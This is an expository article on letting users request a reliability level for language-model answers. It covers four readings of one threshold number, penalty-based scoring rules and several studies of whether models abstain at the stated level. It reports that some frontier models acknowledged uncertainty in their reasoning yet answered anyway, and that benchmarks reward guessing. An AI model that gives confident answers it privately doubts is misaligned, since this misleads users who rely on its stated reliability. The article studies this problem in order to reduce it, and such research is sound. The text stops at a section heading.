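# Letting Users Set How Reliable a Language Model's Answer Must Be

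## What a requested reliability level can mean

Large language models learn to generate text from very large collections of it. Many people now ask them factual questions, but their reliability is uneven. A model may name the capital of France correctly every time but invent the university where a minor chemist studied, in the same fluent tone. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. One way to deal with them is to let the user attach a number to the question, called the requested level, that sets how reliable the answer must be.

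Such a number is useful because longer answers tend to be less reliable. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, for biographies of 183 people at lengths between 100 and 500 words, and checked every statement against Wikipedia and then Google Search. They found that 94.5% of the statements were correct at 100 words and 90.5% at about 500. The number of errors grows faster than those percentages suggest, since longer biographies also contain more statements. Of the three explanations they tested, only exhaustion of facts was supported. The model gives its more reliable material first, so extra length has to come from less reliable material. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) found a much steeper fall in 16 small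 models (1 to 12 billion parameters). When one prompt asked for five facts about a topic, the models got the first right 51% of the time and the fifth 30%.

How much uncertain material a user wants in an answer depends on the use. A doctor checking a drug interaction wants a short answer with nothing false in it. A writer brainstorming for a novel would rather have thirty period details, four of them wrong, than six safe ones. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the general task as producing, for a given question and level, an answer that meets the level and is otherwise as informative as possible. The answer must be informative as well as reliable because an empty answer contains no errors. This definition leaves open what "meets the level" means, and the literature uses at least four meanings that give very different answers for the same number.

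### The terms

A long answer is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong, so *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits texts into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. "Marie Curie was a Polish-born physicist who won two Nobel Prizes" contains three claims: her birthplace, her profession and her prizes. Judging whole sentences would be too coarse, because 40% of the sentences in the paper's ChatGPT-written biographies mixed supported and unsupported claims. A text's score is the fraction of its claims that a chosen source supports, and the paper used Wikipedia as that source. The score gives every claim the same weight, excludes questions that the model declined, and does not account for what an answer leaves out.

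A confidence score is a number that a system assigns to a claim or an answer, and it should be higher when the claim or answer is more likely to be correct. A system might assign 0.99 to Curie's profession and 0.4 to the name of her piano teacher. Calibration is the agreement between these scores and how often the claims are true. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain, and a language system is well calibrated if 70% of the claims it scored 0.7 are true. Calibration is a property of groups of claims, so it does not identify which of the claims scored 0.7 are false.

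Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) describes it in the usual way, as trading coverage, the share of questions a system answers, for lower risk on the questions it still answers. A milder option, called back-off, is to remove doubtful claims or make them less specific. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) illustrates this with Einstein's birthday. If a model's repeated answers disagree about the day and month but agree on 1879, giving only the year is safer than giving any one of the dates and more useful than not answering.

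Two measures describe how well a control works. Adherence is the proportion of outputs that meet the level requested for them. If a hundred users ask for 0.8 and 84 of the answers meet that level, adherence is 84%. Informativeness is how much information an answer gives the user. Most researchers count atomic claims, so a biography with ten claims is twice as informative as one with five. Counting claims ignores precision, however, since "born in 1879" and "born on 14 March 1879" may each count as one claim. Ellinger and Groh instead measure how far an answer narrows the possibilities. For dates, they start from a thousand-year window and use a logarithmic scale on which the exact day scores 1. Their formula gives the right year 0.54 and the right decade 0.36. A wrong answer at any precision loses a full point, and an abstention scores zero.

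### Four readings of one number

Suppose the user asks for 0.8.

On the share reading, a requested level of 80% means that at least 80% of the atomic claims in the answer must be correct. Gong and colleagues use this as their formal condition and write the level as *c*. An advantage of this reading is that anyone with a fact-checker can test a single answer. But the number of errors allowed grows with the answer's length, so an answer with fifty claims may contain ten false ones and still comply. And because all claims have equal weight, a wrong dose lowers the score no more than a wrong year of birth.

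On the per-claim reading, every claim in the answer must have a confidence of at least 0.8. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) uses this reading in one of its baseline prompts, which tells the model to include only information about which it is at least a given percentage confident. This reading is easy to confuse with the share reading, and Gong and colleagues mix the two. Their formal condition concerns the fraction of claims that are correct, while their prompt asks for information in which the model is, say, 80% confident. An answer containing a claim with a confidence of 0.4 can still meet the formal condition if enough of its other claims are reliable, but the wording of the prompt excludes that claim.

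Under the no-error reading, an answer must have at least a 0.8 probability of containing no false claims. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) writes this level as 1−α, where α is the rate of faulty answers the user will tolerate. It enforces the level with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses questions with checked answers (a calibration set) to choose a threshold with a guaranteed error rate on new questions of the same kind. The guarantee is an average over questions. If easy and hard questions are equally common, a system whose answers are error-free 95% of the time on easy questions and 65% of the time on hard ones meets the 0.8 level, but a user who asks only hard questions gets less reliability than they requested. An answer with all its claims removed also counts as error-free.

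The last reading treats the number as a threshold for answering at all. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating a threshold *t* in the instructions, so that a model answers only if its probability of being correct is above *t* and otherwise says that it doesn't know. Its examples are mostly questions with one short answer. For a biography, it suggests counting any response with one or more falsehoods as an error, though it grants that considering degrees would be natural. Under that rule, the threshold applies to the probability that the whole response is free of errors, as in the no-error reading. When that probability is too low, the no-error reading lets the system trim the answer until the rest is safe enough, whereas an answer-or-decline threshold requires it to decline.

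If one takes the share as an expected value, all four readings lead to the same rule for a one-claim answer: give the claim if its confidence is at least 0.8, and otherwise withhold it. (Whether a score of exactly 0.8 passes is a convention.) This may be why the ambiguity, which matters only for long answers, gets so little attention.

The readings also differ in whether a single answer can show a failure, as it can under the share reading. Under the no-error reading, a level of 0.8 allows one answer in five to contain a false claim, so one such answer doesn't show that the system failed. Testing whether a system meets a level defined as a probability requires checking many answers, or many claims with similar scores.

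### One answer at 0.8

For example, a draft biography of a little-known chemist might contain ten claims with perfectly calibrated confidence scores. Four basic claims, such as nationality and profession, score 0.99 each. Three claims about education and posts score 0.9 each, two dates score 0.7 each, and a claim about a prize scores 0.4. The system may delete claims but not add any, except under the answer-or-decline reading, where it may only send the draft or withhold it. In this example, the share reading applies to the expected share of correct claims, which is the average of the confidence scores, and the no-error reading applies to this answer alone.

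| Reading of 0.8 | Condition | Claims the user receives | Expected number of false claims | Chance of no false claim, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | average confidence at least 0.8 | 10 | 1.54 | 0.137 |
| Per claim | each confidence at least 0.8 | 7 | 0.34 | 0.700 |
| No error | chance that all remaining claims are true at least 0.8 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.865 |
| Answer or decline | chance that all ten claims are true above 0.8 | none | none | no answer given |

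The ten confidences add up to 8.46, so the expected share of true claims is 0.846 and all ten can stay, including the one that is more likely false than true. The per-claim reading removes that claim and the two dates, which leaves seven. The no-error reading multiplies the confidences, starting with the strongest. Four claims at 0.99 and one at 0.9 give $0.99^4 \times 0.9 = 0.865$, and a sixth would lower the product to 0.778, just under the requested level, so this reading keeps five. If the system has to send either the whole draft or nothing, the product of all ten confidences is 0.137, far below the threshold, and the user gets "I don't know" even though the system could have supplied the five or seven claims that the other readings keep.

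The readings become stricter in this order in general, not just in the example. If every claim has a confidence of at least 0.8, the average confidence is also at least 0.8, so the per-claim reading is at least as strict as the expected-share reading. The probability that an answer contains no errors can't be higher than the probability that its least likely claim is true, so any answer that passes the no-error reading also passes the per-claim reading.

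The gap between the two readings widens as answers get longer. If errors are independent, a level of 0.8 under the no-error reading allows at most 22 claims with a confidence of 0.99 each, or two with a confidence of 0.9. The ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues collected had about 35 claims on average. Even if every claim were 99% certain, an answer of that length would have roughly a 70% chance of being free of error. A setting of 0.8 is therefore severe under the no-error reading but lax under the share reading, and I would not expect an ordinary user to know which reading a slider uses.

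All of this assumes calibrated scores, and poor calibration harms some readings more than others. Suppose that claims scored 0.9 are true only 75% of the time. Under the per-claim reading, three claims then remain that should have been removed. The five-claim answer has a 0.72 chance of being error-free, well short of the request. The expected share of true claims in the full draft falls only to 0.801, which still meets the request.

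### Independence, and the difference between an average and a promise

The multiplication above assumes that errors are independent, meaning that learning one claim is false does not change the odds that another is false. The expected share does not depend on this assumption, because averages add up the same way whether or not errors are related. The per-claim reading does not depend on it either, because it applies to each claim separately.

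For the two readings that concern the whole answer, we can bound the effect of assuming that errors are independent. Whatever the pattern of errors, the chance that every claim in a set is true is at most the confidence of the least certain claim, and at least 1 minus the sum of the individual chances of error. For the five-claim answer these limits are 0.90 and 0.86, so it passes at 0.8 with or without independence. The limits are 0.90 and 0.76 for six claims, and 0.90 and 0.66 for seven. In this example, only the inclusion of the sixth and seventh claims therefore depends on independence. The draft with all ten claims has at most a 0.4 chance of being entirely true, so the decision to decline stands.

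The evidence suggests that real errors cluster somewhat. In ul Islam and colleagues' five-question prompts, accuracy rose from a baseline of 30% to 57% after four correct answers in a row, and fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues found much less clustering in GPT-4o's biographies, where the correctness of neighbouring claims had a correlation of about 0.1, and that of claims further apart had a correlation close to zero. When they planted errors in the opening sentence and let the model continue, the accuracy of the next sentence dropped by only half a percentage point.

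These results conflict less than they seem to. ul Islam and colleagues chose half their topics from the most viewed Wikipedia pages and half from the least viewed, so a run of correct answers partly reflects a familiar topic. Zhao and colleagues computed their correlation by comparing each claim with the average for its own biography, which removes differences between topics. Someone building a control needs to know whether the confidence scores already reflect how accurate the model is on the topic. If the scores are low across the board for an obscure chemist, they already account for much of the clustering, and multiplying them is a fair approximation. Otherwise, errors will remain concentrated in certain answers.

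When errors bunch, an answer is more likely to be entirely true, so multiplying the confidences gives a cautious estimate for the no-error reading. Bunching doesn't change the expected share of true claims, but it spreads individual answers more widely around that average. This worsens a weakness of the share reading, which lets some answers fall below the requested level even when errors are independent. The draft biography has an expected share of 0.846, and the user asked for 0.8. If errors are independent, about 84% of such drafts have at least eight true claims out of ten, and the other 16% miss the requested level. If errors bunch as tightly as the confidences permit, so that a claim is true only when all those with higher confidence are, just 70% of the drafts reach 0.8.

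Pruning does not always help, either. Deleting the claim with a confidence of 0.4 raises the expected share to 0.896 but lowers the chance of complying from 84% to 77% under independence, because eight of the nine remaining claims must be true, instead of eight of ten. Cutting down to seven claims raises the chance to 96%. A designer who adopts the share reading must still decide whether *c* is a target for the average over many answers or a minimum for each one and, if it is a minimum, how often an answer may fall below it.

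### Earlier work on people and on control codes

People also have to balance being informative against being right. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, had people rank estimates of uncertain quantities and found that their preferences fitted a model in which accuracy and informativeness trade off additively. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, recount one item in which respondents learned that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987 and then chose between two estimates, "140–150" and "50–300". Ninety per cent preferred the narrower estimate, even though it excluded the correct number. People who give estimates seem to favour narrow ranges too. When the 1997 study asked for intervals that would contain the truth 95% of the time, the intervals contained it 43% of the time. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer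 (2002) showed that people adjust how coarse their answers are to balance accuracy and informativeness. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people with little knowledge of a subject often violate their own standard of confidence to say something informative. A "don't know" option let people avoid this conflict. A rater who rewards detail may well push a language model to favour informativeness over accuracy, which is a reason to measure informativeness separately from adherence to the requested reliability level.

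The requested level developed from the control code, a tag in a model's input that sets some property of the output. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a language model on text tagged with properties such as its source or, for product reviews, its star rating, so that a user could request a two-star review by writing the tag. Fillippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, applied the idea to factual support. She scored each example in a set of short biographies by how much of its text the accompanying data table failed to support, divided the examples into five equal groups with a tag for each, and used the tag for the best-supported group when generating. Human raters judged 51% of the ordinary model's sentences faithful to the table. With the tag, the figure rose to 66% under one method of scoring the examples and 76% under another. The first method's sentences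 covered as many table entries as the ordinary model's, and the second's covered slightly fewer. *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020) used tags to set how confident a reply sounds, and *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021) used tags for high, medium and low overlap with the evidence. Because Fillippova's five groups and the three levels of overlap were divisions of the training data, a user who chooses the top tag is requesting text like the best fifth or third of the examples, whatever its error rate. The user therefore cannot use such a tag to request 0.8 under any of the four readings.

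## Writing the level into the prompt

The cheapest way to request a level is to write it into the prompt. This needs no training and no access to the model's internals, and unlike a control tag, an instruction can carry a number with a defined meaning. Most research on such instructions uses the answer-or-decline reading, with its stated threshold *t*, and questions that have one short answer, for which all four readings agree. (Prompting also serves as a baseline in the work on biographies, which a later section covers.)

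### The scoring rule

A request for 75% reliability is ambiguous on its own, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating a scoring rule along with the number. They start from the rule that benchmarks, the standard tests of language models, usually follow: 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Under this rule, even a wild guess has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use it.

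Declining becomes worthwhile only if errors cost something. Under the proposed rule a correct answer earns 1 point, a decline earns 0, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model is right with probability $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$.

At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. Suppose a model faces ten questions and has a 0.8 chance of getting each one right. If it answers them all, it will on average gain 8 points for eight correct answers and lose 6 for two errors, a net of +0.2 per question. With a 0.7 chance, it will on average gain 7 points and lose 9, or −0.2 per question, so it should decline to answer. The penalty rises steeply as *t* approaches 1, reaching 9 at a threshold of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*,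 notes that the preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which would set the threshold at two thirds.

Few users think in thresholds, but many can say how bad an error would be. If an error does λ times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the threshold is λ/(1+λ) (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025). Their paper, *Honesty over Accuracy*, suggests a λ of 1 for homework help, which gives a threshold of 0.5, and 100 for medical diagnosis, which gives 0.99. The user has to measure both the harm and the good against what happens when the model declines. For example, a paralegal might have to search for the answer herself if the model declines. If a right answer saves her ten minutes compared with searching, and a wrong one loses her ninety, then λ is 9 and the threshold is 0.9.

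The same rule can be worded so that an error earns 0, declining earns $t$ and a correct answer still earns 1. Answering then earns $p$ on average, so the break-even point is still $p = t$. To convert scores from the penalty version, multiply them by $1-t$ and add $t$. At $t = 0.75$, this turns −3, 0 and 1 into 0, 0.75 and 1. Kalai and colleagues switched to this wording in the later version of their paper, which *Nature* published in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They prompt the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below the threshold, and add that abstaining earns that percentage of the credit for a correct answer.

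On this second scale, it is easy to see whether a model gains anything by answering. Its average score exceeds that of a model that always declines by

$$\text{coverage}\times(\text{accuracy on answered questions}-t).$$

At a threshold of 0.75, a model that answers 40% of questions with 85% accuracy gains 0.04 points per question. With 70% accuracy, it would lose 0.02. So if a model scores lower than it would by always declining, its answers were less accurate than the requested level.

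A model that follows the rule should normally be right more often than *t*, because the threshold is a minimum for each answer, not a target for the average. If a model's probabilities of being right were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it answered only when the probability was above 0.75, 87.5% of its answers would be right.

### The open rubric and four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues use the term "open rubric" for a test that states its scoring in the prompt. Under a closed rubric, the prompt contains only the question. A closed rubric can also penalise errors, but the model has to answer without being told how large the penalty is. The heavier the penalty, the more often the best-scoring model would decline to answer, so no single model would be best in general unless it were always right. With an open rubric, one model could be best at every threshold by adjusting how often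 it declines.

Horokh and Rizzo (2026) give a related argument against a fixed penalty in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai. They mention an Anthropic evaluation that gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0 for declining to answer. That rule rewards a guess whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, whatever the subject, even though a mistake about an elevator's capacity matters more than one about an acronym.

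Kalai and colleagues want to add stated thresholds to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as the programming test SWE-bench. They worry that a separate hallucination test would have little influence while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. They hope the result will be behavioural calibration, which means that at every threshold, the model answers the questions on which its probability of being right exceeds *t* and declines the others. An auditor can look for this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

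For the *Nature* version, the researchers tested the open rubric on four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and a version of OpenAI's GPT-5. (The lecture notes call the last one GPT-5, but the guide to the experiment code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, names GPT-5.2.) They asked each model the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. Each question was asked under a closed rubric and under open rubrics with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, which correspond to thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

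All four models declined more often under the open rubric, as Horokh and Rizzo report, and Moon adds that they declined more as the threshold rose. But they still didn't decline often enough. At both 0.75 and 0.9, they scored lower than they would have by always declining. By the formula above, this means that when a user asked for 0.9, the models' answers were right less than 90% of the time.

In the case study, the team also tried a crude way to reduce hallucinations. They asked a model the same question twice and replaced its answer with "I don't know" if the two replies disagreed. Horokh and Rizzo report that this lowered net scores under the closed rubric and raised them under the open one. Kalai and colleagues are mainly interested in how an open rubric rewards developers for adding such a check. For users, the result suggests that the models were still answering questions they should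 have declined, and that disagreement between two replies was enough to identify some of those questions.

### What following a threshold requires

A model that declines more often after reading the scoring rule may be following the threshold, or it may only be reacting to the mention of abstaining in the prompt. Moon, an independent researcher, designed experiments to distinguish the two. He lists three requirements for a model to benefit from following a stated threshold. The model must be allowed to decline, it must apply the threshold to a probability of being correct, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability and use it in the decision. Adding "you may reply 'I abstain'" to the prompt meets only the first requirement, yet it can raise the abstention rate on its own.

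His main experiments used 12 checkpoints, or versions of a model saved at different points in training. They came from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. For each model he took the version trained on example answers, the version then trained on preferences between answers, and the final release. He also ran a smaller set of tests on eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The main questions were 500 from the TriviaQA dataset and 500 from PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects.

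On half of these questions, Moon independently varied the threshold stated in the *Nature* wording and whether the prompt included an extra line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". For a selection of the models, the table gives the percentage of questions each declined.

| Model | No rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 | Reply line, no rule | Reply line, *t* = 0.5 | Reply line, *t* = 0.75 | Reply line, *t* = 0.9 |
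|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 checkpoints | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6 | 40 | 36 | 37 | 90 | 97 | 98 | 98 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the reply line raised the average abstention rate of the 12 checkpoints from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should raise it.

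The 12 checkpoints already declined 93% of questions on average, which left little room to decline more. But Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B had plenty of room, and their rates rose by only about 3 points.

Other wording changes at the same threshold also had large effects. The 12 checkpoints declined 24% of questions when Moon stated the rule as point penalties, and 35% and 10% under two paraphrases that kept the threshold at 75%. Asking for a reply of a few words lowered the rate to 9%. Telling the models to say "I don't know" if they did not know, without giving a threshold, produced a higher rate than any of these, 55%. A developer who tried only one phrasing could easily credit the threshold with an effect that came from the wording.

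When the prompt gave the rule without the reply line, all 12 checkpoints scored lower at 0.75 than they would have by always declining. Much of this shortfall could come from a lack of knowledge rather than bad decisions about when to answer, because the checkpoints were right on only 35% to 61% of the questions when Moon forbade them to abstain. He therefore needed a test that does not depend on a model's knowledge.

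### Decisions that reverse

Such a test is possible because raising the threshold can only remove answers. If a model following the rule declines a question at 0.5, its probability of being right is at most 0.5, so it should also decline at 0.75 and 0.9. A model that declines at 0.5 but answers at 0.9 has broken the rule, whatever its probability of being right, as long as that probability was the same under both prompts. Moon checked each question at five thresholds between 0.5 and 0.99. The share of questions with at least one such reversal ranged from 1.4% to 40.1% across the 12 checkpoints and averaged 13.5%.

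With the reply line in place, reversals fell to between 0.2% and 7.6% of questions, but this proves little, since a model that declines everything never reverses. The flat 91% abstention rate is mostly consistent with a model that follows the rule but puts its chance of being right below 50% on nearly every question. The final OLMo 3 model declined 483 of the 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5, and when forced to answer those 483 it was right 32% of the time. Declining them all is far better than answering them all, but it loses the answers the model would have gotten right. Moon found that a threshold applied outside the model to corrected confidence scores, a method the next section covers, could answer 46% of the questions at 0.5, averaged over the 12 checkpoints, with 71% accuracy.

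The reversal rate also depends on what counts as declining. Moon's main grader, a language model, judged the content of each reply and agreed with checked labels on 97% of a random sample of 240 replies. Many of the replies it counted as abstentions did not state this in their first sentence. If only declines stated in the first sentence count, the three OLMo 3 checkpoints show reversals on 32% to 54% of questions and the other nine on at most 2.3%. The evidence that decisions reverse is therefore strong for OLMo 3 and weaker for the rest. Moon also grants that the stated threshold might alter the model's estimate of its chances, and that some reversals may be noise in borderline cases.

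### Supplying the probability

A model could fail to follow a threshold because it misjudges its chances of being correct or because it does not compare them with the threshold. To test the comparison alone, Moon gave each checkpoint a question, the answer it had given earlier, the probability that this answer was correct, and the scoring rule, then asked it whether to give the answer or abstain. The supplied probabilities ran from 20% to 95%, and the thresholds were 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The task required only a comparison of two numbers in the prompt, with no knowledge of the subject.

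When the stated probability is 70%, a model that follows the rule answers at a threshold of 0.5 and abstains at 0.9. At 40% it abstains at both thresholds, and at 95% it answers at both. Moon measured how much the tendency to answer dropped from the lower threshold to the higher one when the stated probability lay between them, then subtracted the drop when the probability lay outside that range. The result is 1 for a model that switches sharply at the threshold and 0 for one that ignores it. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

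A model that shifts gradually from abstaining to answering around the right point can score as low as 0.22, so a low score does not always mean that the model ignores the threshold. But the checkpoints scored far below 0.22, and their switching points were also wrong. When the threshold rose by 0.40, the probability at which the model was equally likely to answer or abstain rose by only 0.07 to 0.31 in OLMo 3 and SmolLM3, and it fell in Tulu 3.

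The Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 model families gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the probability Moon supplied, so the supplied probability did not fully replace their own estimates. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the supplied probability and still barely responded to the threshold, which makes it the clearest case of a model failing to compare the two.

The models did better when Moon removed the content and mentioned only "a quiz question" and a candidate answer. The average score rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints reached 0.30 to 0.51. Among the larger models, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31 with the actual question present, though on only 20 questions each. Both models' abstention rates rose by about 3 points in the table. They could apply the rule to a number they were given, but this did not carry over to decisions about their own answers.

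Moon also asked each checkpoint, in a separate turn, how likely its answer was to be correct. The checkpoints answered questions with a stated confidence above the threshold only 6 percentage points more often than questions below it. Most of the stated confidences were close to 100%, so comparing them with any threshold was of little use. This result is less secure than the others because the effect disappeared when Moon used a simpler word-matching grader, though that grader did much worse on the labelled sample.

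### Evidence that larger models respond

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model and Google's Gemma 3 27B on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, converted to multiple choice with four options. They first required the models to answer, recorded the probability each placed on its chosen option, and corrected these figures using a separate set of questions. They then added a fifth option, to abstain. The recorded confidence predicted which questions the models declined, and its effect was about ten times as large as that of the alternative explanations they considered, such as the kind of question.

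To show that confidence causes the decision, the researchers intervened in Gemma's internal activity. They averaged the activity on 25 questions where the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining, then subtracted the average on 25 where the preference was weak. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new questions made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more. This is good evidence that at least one model has an internal estimate of its confidence and uses it to decide whether to answer.

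However, this part of the study did not test whether a model can compare its estimate with a number the user has chosen, because the prompt contained no threshold. Instead, the team warned the model that some questions might have no correct option, though every question had one, and told it that it was better to be safe than sorry. The team also left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the results describe only models that abstained more often.

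In the last part of the study, which is closer to what a user needs, Kumaran and colleagues prompted models to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it, and give it only if their confidence was above a stated threshold. They conclude that models use their confidence to follow this instruction. Moon summarizes the results more cautiously, reporting that the models abstained more as the threshold rose but departed from it, and that GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. Each question had four options, one of them right, so the best option had at least a 25% chance of being correct. A model that followed the 10% threshold would therefore have answered every question.

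### Frontier models that almost never decline

Mohamadi and colleagues found the opposite failure. They told 11 frontier models that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, allowed them to abstain, and asked them to maximise their expected score. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exams) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and were wrong on more than 10%, and neither rate changed much as the penalty rose. Models trained for lengthy reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, did no better. The team call this penalty-blind and infer that a prompt cannot override training that rewards any answer over none.

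How serious this is depends on the penalty. A model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time averages 0.8 points per question at a penalty of 1 and 0.4 at a penalty of 5, which is still better than always declining. Its average falls to −1.6 at a penalty of 25 and −9.1 at 100. A low abstention rate may be close to correct at the lower penalties. At a penalty of 1, for example, a model should decline only if it is less than 50% sure, and a strong model is rarely that unsure about school mathematics. The damaging evidence comes from the two highest penalties, which correspond to confidence thresholds of about 0.96 and 0.99.

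Even there, an abstention rate near zero could come from overconfidence. A model that estimated a 99.5% chance of being right on every question would be following the rule by answering them all. Moon's checkpoints with the reply line did the opposite, always abstaining, which was consistent with very low estimates of their chances. Mohamadi and colleagues report that some models recognised their uncertainty in their written reasoning and answered anyway, which is hard to explain by overconfidence alone. But they did not run a test like Moon's, with the probability supplied, which could have shown whether the models estimated their chances badly or failed to compare those estimates with the required level. Their remedy is to train models with the penalty, which a later section describes.

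### What the disagreement turns on

| Study | Models | Questions | How the prompt states the level | Does abstention rise with the level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | four frontier models | short factual questions | a decline earns *t* | yes, but scores stay below always declining at 0.75 and 0.9 |
| Kumaran and colleagues | GPT-4o and three open models, 27B to 671B | the same kind, with four options | choose, rate confidence, compare with threshold | yes, but far from the stated level |
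| Mohamadi and colleagues | 11 frontier models | mathematics, medicine, science | an error costs 1 to 100 points | hardly at all |
| Moon | 12 checkpoints, 3B to 8B | short factual questions | a decline earns *t* | no |

The disagreement comes partly from the choice of measure. In Kalai and colleagues' case study, the same four frontier models appear able to follow a threshold if the measure is whether they abstain more as it rises, but not if the measure is whether their answers are accurate enough to justify giving them. None of these studies found a prompted model that could be relied on to deliver the level the user stated, though their results differ on whether stating a level has any effect.

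On that narrower question, the type of model clearly matters. Moon gave the final versions of his four small models the *Nature* wording on questions from SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. None of them declined to answer detectably more often at 0.9 than at 0.75, whereas the frontier models did. With only 200 questions, he could have missed a small effect, but the wording and the kind of question were nearly the same in both tests. Size may explain part of the difference, since in three model families the larger model responded more when Moon supplied the probability. It can't explain all of it, because his two 32-billion-parameter models changed their abstention rates by no more than 3 points between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and Mohamadi and colleagues' frontier models hardly responded either.

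The type of question probably explains much of the contrast between the two sets of frontier models. SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts that a model often hasn't learned, so a higher threshold should change the decision on many of them. On school mathematics, a capable model is right most of the time and may have low confidence in few of its answers. The two studies also used different models and worded the rule differently, so the type of question may not be the only cause.

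Developers can change the wording more easily than any other factor, and Moon reviews several relevant studies. In I-CALM, Zong and colleagues (2026) found that models' willingness to decline depended far more on the reward for declining than on the penalty for errors. This seems to conflict with Moon's own results, since *t* is the reward for declining in the *Nature* wording and raising it had almost no effect. He suggests that the existence of a reward may matter more than its size. Wang and colleagues (2026), using a test called RiskEval, found that models abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the stated penalty, which agrees with the findings of Mohamadi and colleagues. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that frontier models declined more as the penalty grew but still departed from the best policy. The models they tested decided better when the prompt split the task into answering,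 estimating confidence and working out the expected score.

That last result fits the rest of the evidence. The prompt in Kumaran and colleagues' study also spelled out the steps, and Moon's models came closer to the rule when they made the decision without also having to answer a question. So asking for the steps separately is worth trying before giving up on prompting, though the 47% abstention rate at a 10% threshold shows that it doesn't guarantee the right level.

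A developer who wants to use a prompted threshold should run the same questions at several thresholds, and also with the same wording but no number. If abstention rates are similar without the number, the number has little effect. If many questions move from declined to answered as the threshold rises, the model is not applying the rule. If neither problem appears, the developer should check whether the answers given at each threshold are right more often than the threshold requires. The four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' case study failed this last check at 0.75 and 0.9. Those models all date from 2025, so a developer using a newer one has to repeat the test.

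## Scoring confidence and applying the threshold outside the model

Prompted models are bad at comparing their confidence with the level a user requests, but the comparison is easy for ordinary code, so a developer can split the work. The model always answers, a separate procedure gives the answer a confidence score, and a short program shows the answer if the score meets the user's number and "I don't know" if it doesn't. For a long answer, the program does the same with each atomic claim, so the requested level applies to each claim separately.

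This arrangement rules out the reversals that Moon found in prompted models. If the answer and its score stay fixed, raising the level can only remove answers. Whether the remaining answers are accurate enough depends entirely on the score.

### Five ways to get a score

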